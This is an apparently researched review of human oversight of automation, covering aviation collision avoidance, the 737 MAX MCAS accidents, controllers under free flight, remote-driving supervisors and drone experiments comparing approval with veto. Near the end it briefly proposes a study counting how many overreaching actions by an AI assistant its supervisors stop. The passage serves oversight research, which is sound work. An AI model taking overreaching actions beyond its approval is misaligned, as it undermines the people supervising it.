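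*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes ACAS X, the designated successor to TCAS. The designers of ACAS X replaced the fixed five-second pilot delay with a geometric distribution, under which a pilot who has not yet responded has the same chance of responding each second. If that chance were one in five, 67 percent of pilots would respond within five seconds and 89 percent within ten. The designers then calculated in advance, for each combination of altitudes, climb rates and time remaining, which command has the lowest expected total penalty for collisions, needless alerts and changes of command.

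In a simplified version of this calculation, Katz and colleagues show two situations in which the best choice is to issue no command. The first comes early, when the other aircraft is at nearly the same altitude and may end up above or below. Waiting a few seconds will show which way to go. The second comes in the final seconds, when neither a climb nor a descent can prevent the collision. A command is useful between these two periods, so the veto window has to fit there.

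Fixed assumptions about a pilot's response can also make the software's predictions wrong. In July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. A controller had told the Russian crew to descend, and TCAS commanded them to climb. They descended, and so did the DHL crew, whose TCAS command was to descend. About 35 seconds passed between the commands and the collision. The Russian aircraft's TCAS kept predicting adequate separation until the last few seconds because its calculations assumed that the crew were climbing, so it never reversed its command. The Russian crew followed the wrong one of two contradictory instructions, even though 35 seconds is ample for a veto by the invented response times. More time helps an operator only if they can find out which instruction is right.

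### The 737 MAX and the assumption of immediate action

The original version of MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), an automatic trim system on the Boeing 737 MAX, gave pilots no veto window before it acted. It moved the horizontal stabilizer, the adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after they released the switches.

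Two of these aircraft, Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed in October 2018 and March 2019 after a faulty sensor set off MCAS, killing 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examined what Boeing had assumed about pilots during the design's certification.

Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted trim movement, could counter it without exceptional skill or strength, would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, and would follow memorised emergency procedures. US certification guidance permitted these assumptions. The NTSB's report gives no reaction time in seconds. Boeing's safety assessment relied on the word "immediate" to class the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

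Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator. Its engineers moved the simulated stabilizer at the rate and for the duration that MCAS would, and the pilots saw the trim wheel turning, felt the controls grow heavier and watched the nose drop. But the engineers did not simulate the sensor failure that could trigger MCAS. That failure would also have set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the controls to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The test therefore left out most of what would make a real failure hard to understand.

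On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS first moved the stabilizer for nine seconds. The captain began to counter the movement about three seconds after it ended, or 12 seconds after it started, and only partly reversed it. Five seconds after he stopped, MCAS moved the stabilizer again. He fully countered that movement, and the crew then discussed and used the switches that cut power to the electric trim. But the aircraft was still out of trim, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the controls to hold it level. Half a minute before impact, the flight recorder showed brief electric trim inputs, which indicates that the power was back on. MCAS operated again five seconds later, and the aircraft dived.

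The Lion Air captain countered the stabilizer movements for minutes. Barshi, Degani and colleagues describe in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* how his stick shaker started as the aircraft left the ground and never stopped. The first officer had trouble finding the checklist for unreliable airspeed. The captain returned the stabilizer to a safe position after each of 21 successive activations but never mentioned this aloud. He then handed control to the first officer, who did not trim enough to keep up.

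Barshi and colleagues also describe a design trap in which pulling back on the control column stops the autopilot from moving the trim the wrong way but does not stop MCAS. Boeing disabled this stop function while MCAS was active because MCAS was meant to work while a pilot was pulling back. The pilots had no display showing which system was moving the stabilizer.

Both crews noticed and countered the movement, so slow reactions cannot be the main explanation. They had trouble understanding its cause, and a longer pause before each movement would have helped little with that. On a flight the previous day, a different crew faced the same fault in the same Lion Air aircraft. After several activations they cut power to the electric trim, switched it back on, saw the problem return, then switched it off again and flew to their destination using the manual trim wheel.

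The case also shows the problem with an override that lasts only five seconds. If a pilot has a 95 percent chance of fully countering each activation, and the attempts are independent, the chance of countering 21 in a row is about 34 percent. An operator who has stopped an action should not have to stop it repeatedly, especially while also looking for the cause.

The NTSB criticised the assumption that pilots would respond immediately and correctly. It did not analyse the accident pilots' actions, which it left to the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigations. It recommended that manufacturers who rely on such responses first consider every alert that could accompany the failure. The same applies to a veto window, because response times measured in a quiet test with one announcement will be too short for a cockpit with five announcements.

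### Pulling up when there is no time to ask

Sometimes the longest usable window is shorter than the time any person needs to respond. A fighter pilot in a steep dive may be unconscious from the force of a hard turn, or may have lost track of which way is up. An unconscious pilot cannot notice a warning, so the chance of noticing in the formula is zero, and the product is zero however long the window is.

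The US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in 2014. The system continuously calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. It starts the pull-up when any further delay would leave too little room to recover. In 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona, and the system recovered his F-16 while his instructor was calling on the radio for him to pull up.

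Adding a veto window before the pull-up would be dangerous. In a hypothetical case, an F-16 diving at 60 degrees and 500 knots loses about 730 feet of height every second. If the system waited 10 seconds for a veto after the last safe moment to pull up, the aircraft would need 7,300 feet that it doesn't have. If the countdown began 7,300 feet higher, pilots would get announcements during many ordinary dives that they intended to end themselves. They would have to keep vetoing, or would switch the system off.

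The designers therefore made the system act as late as possible. A pilot in control would almost always have pulled up by then, so a continuing dive is strong evidence that the pilot needs help. Symbols on the pilot's display move towards each other as the moment approaches, which gives an alert pilot some warning. The pilot can still override the manoeuvre with a switch on the stick. Dropping the veto is acceptable here because the system performs one brief, well-tested manoeuvre, and a needless pull-up does little harm compared with hitting the ground.

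Operators of missile defences may have only seconds to veto a launch, but a wrong launch can destroy a friendly aircraft. If an action is urgent and would do serious harm if wrong, no window can make the veto effective. The designer has to get the operator's decision earlier, for instance by having them set the conditions for the action in advance, or give up the automatic action.

### Counting down for a pilot who may be unconscious

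Loss of cabin pressure allows more time. At 35,000 feet, a person without extra oxygen has roughly 30 to 60 seconds of useful consciousness. After that they may still be awake but can no longer make sensible decisions. In 2005, the crew of Helios Airways flight 522 became incapacitated when their Boeing 737 failed to pressurise. The autopilot kept the aircraft at altitude until it ran out of fuel near Athens, and all 121 people on board died.

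Some aircraft have an automatic emergency descent. In one type, the avionics monitor whether the pilot is touching any controls. After a long period without input, the display shows a message asking whether the pilot is alert, followed by more urgent messages and a countdown. If the pilot presses a key, the sequence stops. Otherwise the autopilot descends to an altitude where the air is breathable. In other versions, a cabin pressure alarm starts the sequence.

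Unlike the windows discussed so far, this one tests whether anybody is there to object, and the descent itself is nearly always safe. The designer wants almost every healthy pilot to answer in time and almost no incapacitated pilot to be left waiting. Answering takes only a key press, which is easier than judging a plan. With the invented response times, 13 percent of healthy pilots would miss a 20-second prompt. If they missed each further prompt independently at the same rate, 1.7 percent would miss two and 0.2 percent would miss three. In practice, a pilot who misses one prompt because of a loud cabin or a long call will probably miss the next one too, which is a good reason to change the sound as well as repeat the message.

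Three prompts take a minute, and a pilot short of oxygen at 35,000 feet may stay usefully conscious for no longer than that. This matters less than it would for a veto, because the aircraft can descend without the pilot. But if the cabin has lost pressure, everyone is short of oxygen during that minute, so a pressure alarm justifies a shorter countdown than the pilot's silence alone.

Garmin, a maker of aircraft electronics, went further with Autoland, first approved for a small propeller aircraft in 2020. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot does not respond. It then chooses an airport, sends automated radio messages, lands the aircraft and stops the engine. A pilot can cancel it at any time by disconnecting the autopilot.

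Its first use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air landed itself at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. The automated radio message told controllers that the pilot was incapacitated, and some early news coverage took this to mean that the pilot had fallen ill. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said that the aircraft had lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, that both pilots had put on their oxygen masks, and that the system had engaged automatically because of the cabin pressure. By its account, the pilots were conscious and able to fly, and they chose to leave the system on although they had the whole flight to the runway to override it.

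## Deciding when to step in

Under management by exception, operators often supervise without a veto window, which would give them one announced action to judge and a set time to judge it. For example, an air traffic controller watching dozens of aircraft whose crews choose their own routes is not told when a decision is due. The controller has to notice a problem forming, judge whether the crews involved will resolve it, and work out what to do if they won't.

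Writers on automation often call a person in this position a "human on the loop". *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of such phrases, notes that the label usually means the person could intervene but does not have to, and argues that it conveys little about what control or oversight the person has. The supervisor is there to handle cases that nobody planned for. The National Research Council wrote in 1997 that designers cannot foresee every situation, and that automation was far from able to detect its own failures and decide what to do about them.

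### Anomalies and exceptions

Dekker and Woods argue that research on supervisory control had not distinguished anomalies from exceptions. An anomaly is behaviour in the process that departs from the standard or from what people expect. An exception is a judgement that others are not handling a developing situation well, or soon won't be. By these definitions, Taylor's assistant, who marked departures from past averages, was finding anomalies.

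Suppose two airliners are on course to pass within two miles of each other, where the rules require five. This is an anomaly, but if both crews have seen the problem and one is about to turn, it is not an exception and the controller can leave them alone. If one crew has stopped answering its radio, there may be an exception even while the aircraft are still 40 miles apart. Radar shows the distance between the aircraft, but the controller also needs to know what the crews have noticed and what they intend to do.

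Dekker and Woods cite research in which effective supervisors looked for information about the process and about how others were managing it, rather than waiting for reports. This is hard when the process is opaque. In the 1970s, supervisors of newly automated steel mills could see little of what the controls were doing. They were unsure how a manual correction would interact with one the computer might already be making, and often let anomalies escalate.

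### A silent aircraft under free-flight rules

Under "free flight", the 1990s American plan to let crews choose their own routes, controllers would step in when aircraft could not resolve a conflict, when traffic grew too dense, or when safety required restrictions. Because no such system existed to observe, Dekker and Woods invented "future incidents", plausible failures in the planned system, and had working professionals deal with them under the proposed rules.

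For the most fully reported incident, four air traffic controllers with an average of almost 14 years' experience, an airline dispatcher and a pilot studied mocked-up pages from future handbooks. They then gathered in front of a static picture of a radar display showing two crossing streams of traffic. One aircraft was transmitting 7600, the transponder code for a radio failure. It had reported starting a climb just before its radio and altitude reporting failed. Its flight plan led to the airline's home base, so the crew might continue to their own maintenance hangars or land at the nearest suitable airport.

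The group first tried to predict what the aircraft would do. Its last reported altitude was 33,000 feet, but one participant pointed out that it could be at 37,000. One controller expected it to head for the nearest suitable airport, and another expected it to fly to its destination and hold there until its estimated arrival time. The pilot doubted that most crews would continue to their home base. Procedures for radio failure existed, but they only indicate what a crew might do. One controller suggested asking the airline's dispatchers, who might be able to infer a climb or descent from engine data, but others did not want the extra coordination.

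The controllers then considered ways of intervening, each lighter than the one before.

| Proposal | Objection |
|---|---|
| Take direct control of all incoming aircraft and keep them five miles apart | "A mad scramble", and perhaps twice the spacing needed |
| Leave the crews free, but have them announce every manoeuvre first | A busy controller could not deal with all the messages |
| Take control of only the aircraft at the front of the stream | Nobody could tell what those behind would do, and some might end up in conflict |
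| Warn incoming crews about the silent aircraft | Nobody knew what it would do, so the warning would say little |

After the controllers had rejected all four, one asked, "Since we don't have all the parameters, do we have to do anything?" Another remarked that the incoming crews would have a better view of the silent aircraft on their own collision avoidance displays. The controllers had persuaded themselves not to get involved. The argument about the displays was doubtful, because collision avoidance equipment gets other aircraft's altitudes from their transponders. Without altitude reporting, the displays might have shown where the silent aircraft was but not how high.

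Six people discussing one incident cannot show how often controllers would end up doing nothing. The participants worked from a still picture and decided for themselves how events unfolded. Dekker and Woods deliberately set no time limit so that the group would explore as many possibilities as it could. Time pressure would have made the choices harder, but it might also have forced a decision. A lone controller with real aircraft on the screen would probably have tried something before hearing every objection to it. The researchers report similar difficulties in their other studies, which covered turbulence, thunderstorms and loss of cabin pressure, but those studies used the same method and incidents chosen to expose weaknesses in the plan.

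### Why early and late are both hard

The controllers had to decide when to intervene, how many aircraft to include, and how much authority to take from each. These decisions depended on one another.

Air traffic controllers deciding when to step in face what Dekker and Woods call a double bind. An early intervention has to be broad, because nobody yet knows which aircraft the problem will affect. A broad intervention reduces how much traffic the airspace can carry, adds to the controller's workload, and annoys crews who see no reason for it. If the controller waits for better evidence, the situation may deteriorate until only close control of particular aircraft will help. The controller then has time to instruct only a few of them, which leaves some aircraft under control and others flying as they please in the same airspace.

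A little arithmetic shows when the double bind arises. Let p be the chance that the crews will fail to resolve the problem themselves, and s the chance that stepping in now would resolve it. Stepping in has a cost, C, whether or not the crews needed help, and an unresolved problem does harm H. Intervening is worthwhile if

p × s × H > C, or p × s > C/H

As time passes, evidence accumulates and p moves towards 0 or 1, while s falls. In this invented example, H is ten times C, so the product of p and s has to exceed 0.10 to justify stepping in. Both crews turn out to be heading for failure, but the evidence arrives later for the silent aircraft.

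| Time left | Chance that stepping in works (s) | Ordinary conflict: p | Ordinary conflict: p × s | Silent aircraft: p | Silent aircraft: p × s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 95 percent | 5 percent | 0.05 | 5 percent | 0.05 |
| 6 minutes | 70 percent | 30 percent | 0.21 | 10 percent | 0.07 |
| 2 minutes | 10 percent | 80 percent | 0.08 | 80 percent | 0.08 |

In the ordinary conflict, the controller should wait at first and step in at six minutes. With the silent aircraft, intervening is not worthwhile at any of the three times, even the last, when the crews will probably fail. A controller who reasons well throughout would therefore do nothing, so the group's passivity may have been a reasonable response to a badly designed role.

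Stepping in can cause danger as well as delay, so a ratio of ten may be more reasonable than it looks, even when the harm could be a collision. The participants thought that taking over only part of a stream could make matters worse, and a hurried takeover of the whole stream could also put aircraft into conflict.

Dekker and Woods say that training and experience cannot remove the dilemma, but this goes further than their evidence, since their participants had only just learned the rules. Practice might let controllers act faster, which would keep s higher for longer. Ways of intervening that take less effort would also help. In one of the studies, controllers found that telling aircraft in general where not to go was sufficient, and easier than telling each one where to go. If C is halved in the example, the silent aircraft's product passes the new limit of 0.05 at six minutes.

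### Handing the decision to an alarm

Designers often try to spare the supervisor this judgement with a threshold alarm, which goes off when a measurement crosses a fixed value. Free-flight planners proposed one based on traffic density. With such an alarm, the designer faces the same dilemma and has to settle it in advance for every future case.

A sensitive alarm goes off before anyone can tell whether the problem is real, and it doesn't take into account what the controller knows about the traffic. With a less sensitive alarm, the controller takes over when the situation is already deteriorating. If there is a good moment to intervene, as in the ordinary conflict above, a well-chosen threshold can help the controller find it, but no setting works well for the silent aircraft.

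An alarm of this kind also detects anomalies rather than exceptions. A computer can predict that two aircraft will pass too close much more easily than it can determine whether their crews are already dealing with the problem. The alarm also makes the work fully automatic before the threshold and fully manual after it, so a controller who disagrees with the automation can only take over.

Dekker and Woods suggest that automation continuously report how much effort it needs to stay on target, so that the supervisor can look into a difficulty before it becomes a crisis. For example, an autopilot that needs more and more control force to hold the wings level could show that trend. This would help, but their own participants had complained about constant messages. One controller said of crews who announced every climb and turn, "I couldn't care less!" The automation would have to leave most difficulties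 off the display, and choosing which ones to show would again require a threshold.

### Why early intervention teaches so little

Supervisors may struggle to learn from experience when to step in, because a successful early intervention removes the evidence of whether it was necessary. Suppose a controller steps in early 100 times, and the crews would have failed to keep the aircraft apart in five of those cases. All 100 end safely, and the record would look the same if the crews had needed help every time or never.

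Controllers learn more from late interventions than from early ones, because a near miss is visible. Dekker and Woods suggest that controllers may therefore alternate between the two. After a close call, they start to step in early. When nothing goes wrong, the interventions begin to look excessive, and controllers drift back to waiting until the next close call. This hypothesis is plausible, but it is based on conversations with practitioners rather than a count of interventions. One way to check whether an intervention was needed would be to replay the recorded traffic in a simulator without it, although somebody would have to guess what the crews would have done.

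### What monitoring does to awareness

A controller must already know the traffic well to judge an exception. Controllers learn a great deal about the aircraft by issuing instructions, and a controller who only watches loses that source of knowledge. Researchers tested how much this matters in three simulator experiments.

*Effect of Free Flight Conditions on Controller Performance, Workload, and Situation Awareness* (Endsley, Mogford and colleagues, 1997) compared four arrangements in a simulation with ten air traffic controllers from Jacksonville, Florida. In the first, aircraft flew their usual routes. In the second, they flew direct routes but needed clearance to deviate. In the third, crews deviated as they wished and announced it, and in the fourth they deviated without notice. The simulation paused at random moments so the researchers could question the controllers about the traffic.

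When crews gave no notice, controllers made seven operational errors, in which aircraft typically come closer together than the rules allow. They made six in total under the other three arrangements. Endsley and colleagues considered the numbers too small for statistical conclusions. If each of the 13 errors had been equally likely to occur under any of the four arrangements, seven or more would have occurred under the no-notice arrangement about 2 percent of the time. But that calculation treats the errors as independent, and one struggling controller could have made several.

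The controllers also knew less about the traffic at the higher levels of free flight, including where aircraft were, which sector they would enter next and whether they were following their clearances. But aircraft were less predictable at those levels, so the experiment does not show how much of this loss came from the controllers' reduced role.

*Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control* (Willems and Truitt, 1999) better isolated the effect of the controller's role. Sixteen controllers each worked four half-hour scenarios. In two they controlled the traffic as usual, and in the other two they monitored recorded traffic that an expert had controlled. They performed each role once under a light load, with a new aircraft entering about every two minutes, and once under a heavy load, with one entering every minute.

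About every five minutes, a researcher rang the controller and asked a question, such as which of two aircraft was higher. The controllers could look at the screen, so their response times measured how quickly they could find information about the traffic, not how much they remembered. When they monitored heavy traffic, they took about twice as long to answer questions about the present as in the other three conditions, where they were equally fast. They took no longer to answer questions about the future. At the end of each scenario, controllers who had been monitoring also matched fewer labels to the right aircraft.

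The controllers rated their workload lower when monitoring and did not think their awareness had suffered. Controllers in the Endsley experiment likewise saw no difference in their own performance when crews deviated on their own, though observers rated it lower. A supervisor who has lost track of the traffic without noticing has no reason to look harder or ask for help.

The largest effect on timing comes from *The Role of the Air Traffic Controller in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2001). Controllers either detected and resolved conflicts or only clicked a button to report them, with an average of 11 aircraft in moderate traffic and 17 in heavy traffic. A secondary summary, *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, gives the detailed figures, which need some caution because it lists 14 controllers while the paper's abstract lists 18.

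Controllers detected conflicts an average of 251 seconds in advance when they were in control and 197 seconds in advance when they were monitoring. Monitoring delayed detection by 118 seconds in heavy traffic but caused no delay in moderate traffic. That delay is much longer than the few seconds that pilots take to respond to a collision command, and it occurred in the dense traffic that free flight was supposed to accommodate.

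Heavier traffic made controllers miss more conflicts (65 percent, compared with 15 percent in moderate traffic), but monitoring did not. Advance warning times can be measured only for detected conflicts, so the heavy-traffic delay is probably based on about a third of the conflicts. Monitoring did not reduce mental workload either. The researchers suggest that active controllers had the extra work of resolving conflicts but found the traffic easier to follow.

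The monitors in these last two experiments were more passive than an operator under management by exception, because they had no real power to change what the aircraft did. Willems and Truitt suggest that some may not have bothered to make plans that the traffic would not follow. Controllers who knew they might have to take over could stay more alert. On the other hand, Willems and Truitt's sessions lasted half an hour, and attention in monitoring jobs often declines only after much longer.

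### Automated separation

In later NASA trials, computers on the ground, rather than crews, were responsible for separating aircraft. *A Controller-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Homola, Prevot and colleagues, 2010) describes a concept in which software detects and resolves conflicts and alerts the controller to those it leaves for a person. It describes the controller's job as monitoring the automation and managing situations by exception.

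An alert that the software has no solution is close to the alarm that Dekker and Woods criticised, since the controller hears of a problem when the automation has reached its limit. It does have one advantage over an alarm based on traffic density, because it signals an exception and not just busy airspace.

In *Automation for Separation Assurance, Weather Avoidance and Schedule Conformance*, Prevot, Mercer and colleagues (2011) reported high throughput, excellent efficiency and good adherence to schedules in simulations run in 2010. The main problem arose when several demands coincided, and more aircraft flew into storm cells when arrival times were tight and storms were growing. The team then revised the tools and procedures, and concluded that further refinement would let the approach routinely exceed what was achievable at the time. However, they were evaluating their own prototype, and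 high throughput does not show how well a controller who has been monitoring for an hour would handle a conflict that the software could not solve.

### A missing alert in remote driving

The controllers in Dekker and Woods's study persuaded themselves not to act, but people who supervised simulated driverless cars tended to do the opposite. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) had 24 participants at Coventry University watch video from fleets of three, five, seven and nine vehicles, for 15 minutes each. The vehicles stopped from time to time, usually for about 20 seconds. Participants had to spot any that were stuck and pass them to another operator, who would in theory take over.

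A stopped car is an anomaly, but it is an exception only if it is stuck. To help participants tell the difference, the screen showed a timer for each stop and a short message giving the reason, such as congestion. A coloured border showed the vehicle's own assessment, with green for moving, amber for stopped but probably only temporarily, and red for possibly unable to move off. The amber alert appeared after ten seconds.

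Bogg and Birrell expected participants to miss more stuck vehicles without the amber alert. To test this, they withheld the alert from one vehicle's last stop in each trial. Half of these stops called for an intervention and half did not. Participants intervened significantly more often without the alert in both kinds of stop (p = 0.004 and p = 0.002).

The alert therefore reduced both needless interventions and those the researchers intended participants to make. It made people less inclined to act but did not help them tell a stuck car from a waiting one. The messages did help with that, but people who follow messages as closely as these participants did will also follow a wrong one. Participants intervened in 92 percent of stops in which the message requested help and left the vehicle alone in 94 percent of those in which it did not.

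Bogg and Birrell attribute the extra interventions to the discomfort of watching something unfinished and a preference for acting over waiting. Participants were more likely to intervene the longer a vehicle stood still (a correlation of 0.83). This may partly reflect good judgement, because the stops that needed help were longer by design. But among stops that needed no help, those in which somebody intervened lasted 30 seconds on average, compared with 19 for all such stops. More than half of the needless interventions came while passengers were getting in or out, when the screen showed no updates on progress. One participant explained that after a while without new information, a deliberate stop began to look like a malfunction.

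A simpler explanation for the effect of the missing alert is that participants noticed contradictory signals and had good reason to suspect a fault. If the border stayed green when the alert was withheld, it indicated a moving vehicle while the video and timer showed a stationary one. Each altered stop was also the last for its vehicle, so tiredness or growing impatience may have contributed.

Stepping in was much easier for the remote supervisors than for the air traffic controllers. The supervisors could pass a car to somebody else with almost no effort, so even a slight suspicion justified it. The controllers would have had to take on a stream of aircraft themselves. A real remote operations centre would have a limited number of drivers to take the calls, so its supervisors might learn to wait before passing a car on.

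Bogg and Birrell recommend sending the supervisor a message when the vehicle is performing as expected, and no message when its software is unsure. Silence would then prompt the supervisor to look. But a broken data link or frozen software also produces silence, and a supervisor watching nine vehicles may not notice that one message is missing.

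## Experiments that compare the two arrangements

Most of the experiments described so far tested only one arrangement. Olson and Sarter's pilots, for example, worked only under management by consent, so nobody can tell from their missed faults whether they would have done better with a veto. A direct comparison requires giving comparable people the same task under both arrangements. Two teams tried this in the early 2000s with people who supervised simulated military drones. The teams' results conflict, partly because operators did not use the veto as intended and partly because one team did not really test approval.

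### Approval and veto with up to four drones

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception in an experiment where people supervised one, two or four simulated drones. Under management by exception, operators had a limited time to veto each of the computer's suggestions. The researchers also varied how accurate the computer's advice was.

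Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, report that management by consent produced the best performance and situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Workload ratings were not always better under consent. Performance under manual control fell sharply as the number of drones rose, so some automation was clearly necessary.

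The results for trust are harder to interpret. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, a 2007 review by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, reports that when the system became less reliable, trust fell as the number of drones rose, but improved when operators took an active part in planning and carrying out decisions. This greater trust would favour consent only if the operators also caught the system's mistakes, and someone who trusts bad advice may check it less.

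Neither summary gives the size of the advantage for consent, so the 2002 study supports ranking the two arrangements but not estimating how much an operator would gain from approving each action.

### Operators who did not wait for the timer

Ruff, Calhoun, Draper and colleagues (2004) then compared consent and exception with two or four drones. According to Mitchell and colleagues, they found no significant difference between the arrangements in performance or workload, although four drones were harder to supervise than two. In a follow-up experiment, they used four drones and varied the veto window. Performance was again equal under the two arrangements, but shorter windows raised the operators' workload and worsened their performance.

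The operators' behaviour probably explains the tie. When the computer announced an action, operators under management by exception consistently carried it out themselves instead of letting the timer run out. In effect, they were approving actions before a deadline, so the situation in which the two arrangements differ most, when the operator does nothing, rarely arose.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the operators either did not evaluate the computer's recommendations properly or did not trust them. The operators may also have been impatient. If the window is 10 seconds and an operator decides after four, acting at once saves six seconds, or five minutes over 50 proposals. The researchers measured how long the tasks took, so an operator who agreed with the computer had a good reason not to wait for it to act. Counting the actions that the timer carried out, and how many of them were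 faulty, would help to separate these explanations.

Later summaries disagree about the 2004 study. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues write that both Ruff studies showed consent to be superior. Mitchell and colleagues report that the 2004 study found no difference, as do Cummings and Mitchell in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. The 2005 account is the most detailed and also describes the follow-up experiment, whereas the review covers both studies in a few sentences. The 2004 study is therefore better treated as showing no difference, so only the 2002 study found consent superior.

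### Scheduling strikes for four drones

Mitchell and colleagues ran their own experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which the article by Cummings and Mitchell also describes. Twelve people each supervised four drones that had to destroy 19 targets in 30 minutes. Each target had a 10-second period for arming the weapon, followed by a 20-second period for firing it. Participants also had to steer drones around threats, answer questions from commanders, and change the plan when new orders arrived. Each person worked through one session with seven unexpected events and another with 13.

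The researchers randomly assigned three participants to each of four kinds of help:

- a table of times and targets
- the same information as a coloured timeline
- the timeline with busy periods highlighted and advice on which target to postpone
- the timeline with automatic arming and firing, which the operator could veto

In the last group, a box with a countdown appeared up to 30 seconds before each action. In the other three groups, participants armed and fired the weapons themselves.

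Cummings and Mitchell compare the third group with management by consent, but the computer in that group gave advice about the schedule and never proposed an action that it would carry out on approval. A participant who agreed with the advice had to request a postponement from a simulated higher authority, which could refuse. The researchers left out level 5 on Sheridan's scale, which is true management by consent, because they considered it similar to the levels they tested. The advice concerned the timing of targets, while the veto concerned arming and firing, so the two groups differed in what the computer helped with as well as in who started the action.

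In the session with more unexpected events, the veto group scored significantly higher than the advice group (p = 0.032), but not significantly higher than the groups with the plain table or timeline. In the quieter session, the four groups performed about equally.

Cummings and Mitchell blame the advice group's poor result on the postponement button. A request made 15 minutes ahead was almost certain to succeed, while one made at the last moment always failed. The highlighted busy periods led participants to try to fix the whole schedule, and they kept asking for delays until it was too late, while other drones needed attention. The result is a useful warning about decision aids that point out distant problems to a busy person, but it has little to do with approval.

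Later writing blurred the distinction. Cummings and Mitchell describe the advice condition as a form of management by consent and report that it did worst. In a review citing the group's own drone research, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues then wrote that performance can fall dramatically under management by consent when workload is high. The review does not mention that operators in this experiment had nothing to approve.

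### Wrong targets and the cost of silence

During the sessions, commanders cancelled some of the targets. A red message and a sound announced each change, and a participant who missed it could destroy a target that was no longer allowed. Participants made this mistake eight times, seven of them in the busier session. Each participant nominally had three chances to make it in that session and two in the quieter one, which gives error rates of roughly 19 and 4 percent.

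Mitchell and colleagues emphasise that the veto group made more of these errors than the timeline and advice groups. Cummings and Mitchell see this as a possible case of automation bias, in which participants let the computer fire without checking its targets against the latest orders. However, the group with the plain table also made more errors than the timeline and advice groups, and its members pressed the fire button themselves, so over-reliance on automatic firing can't explain their mistakes. The differences between the groups were far from statistically significant (p = 0.878), and with three people per group, one distracted person could have produced them.

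The count also combines two kinds of mistake. A participant who fires by hand at a cancelled target has taken a wrong action, which the researchers call an error of commission. A participant in the veto group could let the computer fire at that target by doing nothing, which fits the researchers' definition of an error of omission, but they counted both as commission. If they had separated the two, they could have examined whether people are more likely to overlook a cancelled order when the computer is about to act than when they must act themselves, which designers need to know.

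### What the veto did for workload and awareness

The veto did not appear to free up the operator's attention. Participants' ratings of their workload did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.779). The researchers also timed how quickly participants answered the commanders' questions, as a measure of spare capacity. The veto group was about as slow as the group with the table, and both were slower on average than the other two. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people who no longer carried out the actions had to work harder to keep track of them.

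Yet the veto group scored best on understanding the current situation. Part of this advantage may come from how the researchers measured understanding. They based the score on how often a drone flew into danger without the operator stepping in, and on how long drones waited at targets because the operator had not noticed them. In the veto group, the computer armed and fired on time, so drones would seldom wait for that reason, even if the operator was looking elsewhere.

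The two publications also give different sources for these scores. The 2005 report used an observer's ratings because participants' answers to the commanders' questions did not match those ratings. The article reports the same p-values but attributes them to the answers. The awareness scores are therefore the weakest evidence for the veto. The shorter waiting times are better supported, at least in comparison with the table (p = 0.022).

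The table below sets out the four experiments.

| Experiment | Approval | Veto | Performance and errors | Workload and trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruff and colleagues, 2002: one, two or four drones | Computer acts once the operator approves | Limited time to stop the action | Consent did best | Workload not always lower under consent; trust improved with active involvement |
| Ruff and colleagues, 2004: two or four drones | Same | Same | No significant difference | No significant difference in workload |
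| Ruff and colleagues, 2004, follow-up: four drones | Same | Time limit varied | No difference between arrangements; worse with shorter limits | Workload rose with shorter limits |
| Mitchell and colleagues, 2005: four drones | None; advice on the schedule only | Up to 30 seconds to stop arming or firing | Veto beat advice in the busy session; too few wrong targets to compare | No difference in rated workload; trust not among the measures |

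### Near comparisons in other fields

Researchers in other fields have come close to this comparison, but their experiments did not include both arrangements. Pritchett and Fleming's pilots had no proposal to approve when they flew collision-avoidance commands by hand, and the controllers who only watched traffic in Willems and Truitt's experiment could not veto anything.

The experiments on software agents by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues compared different forms of approval. Anthropic did compare approval with automatic review, but the review gave users no countdown in which to object.

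Yan's simulated day could easily provide the missing comparison. One group would approve each action as before, and another would see the same descriptions with a countdown, after which the assistant would go ahead unless someone objected. The researcher could then count how many overreaching actions each group stopped. Participants would also need another task to do at the same time. Otherwise the second group would watch the countdown closely and never let an action through because they were busy, as people might be in practice.

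### How many drones, and how many decisions

The number of tasks is an obvious candidate for explaining why consent won in one study and not in another. Researchers who study robots use a simple formula for how many vehicles one person can supervise:

vehicles = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time is how long the operator spends on it each time. If a drone can operate alone for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one person can supervise four.

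The formula assumes that the operator turns to each drone the moment it needs help. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) argue that such estimates must account for waiting times. In the 2005 version, the denominator includes both the interaction time and the time a drone waits in a queue or for the operator to notice it. If that waiting averages 15 seconds, the answer in the example drops from four drones to three.

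Replacing approvals with vetoes shortens the interaction time. If it saves 10 of the 30 seconds, the estimate rises from 3 drones to about 3.6. But if the operator is less involved and takes 10 seconds longer to notice trouble, the estimate falls back to 3.

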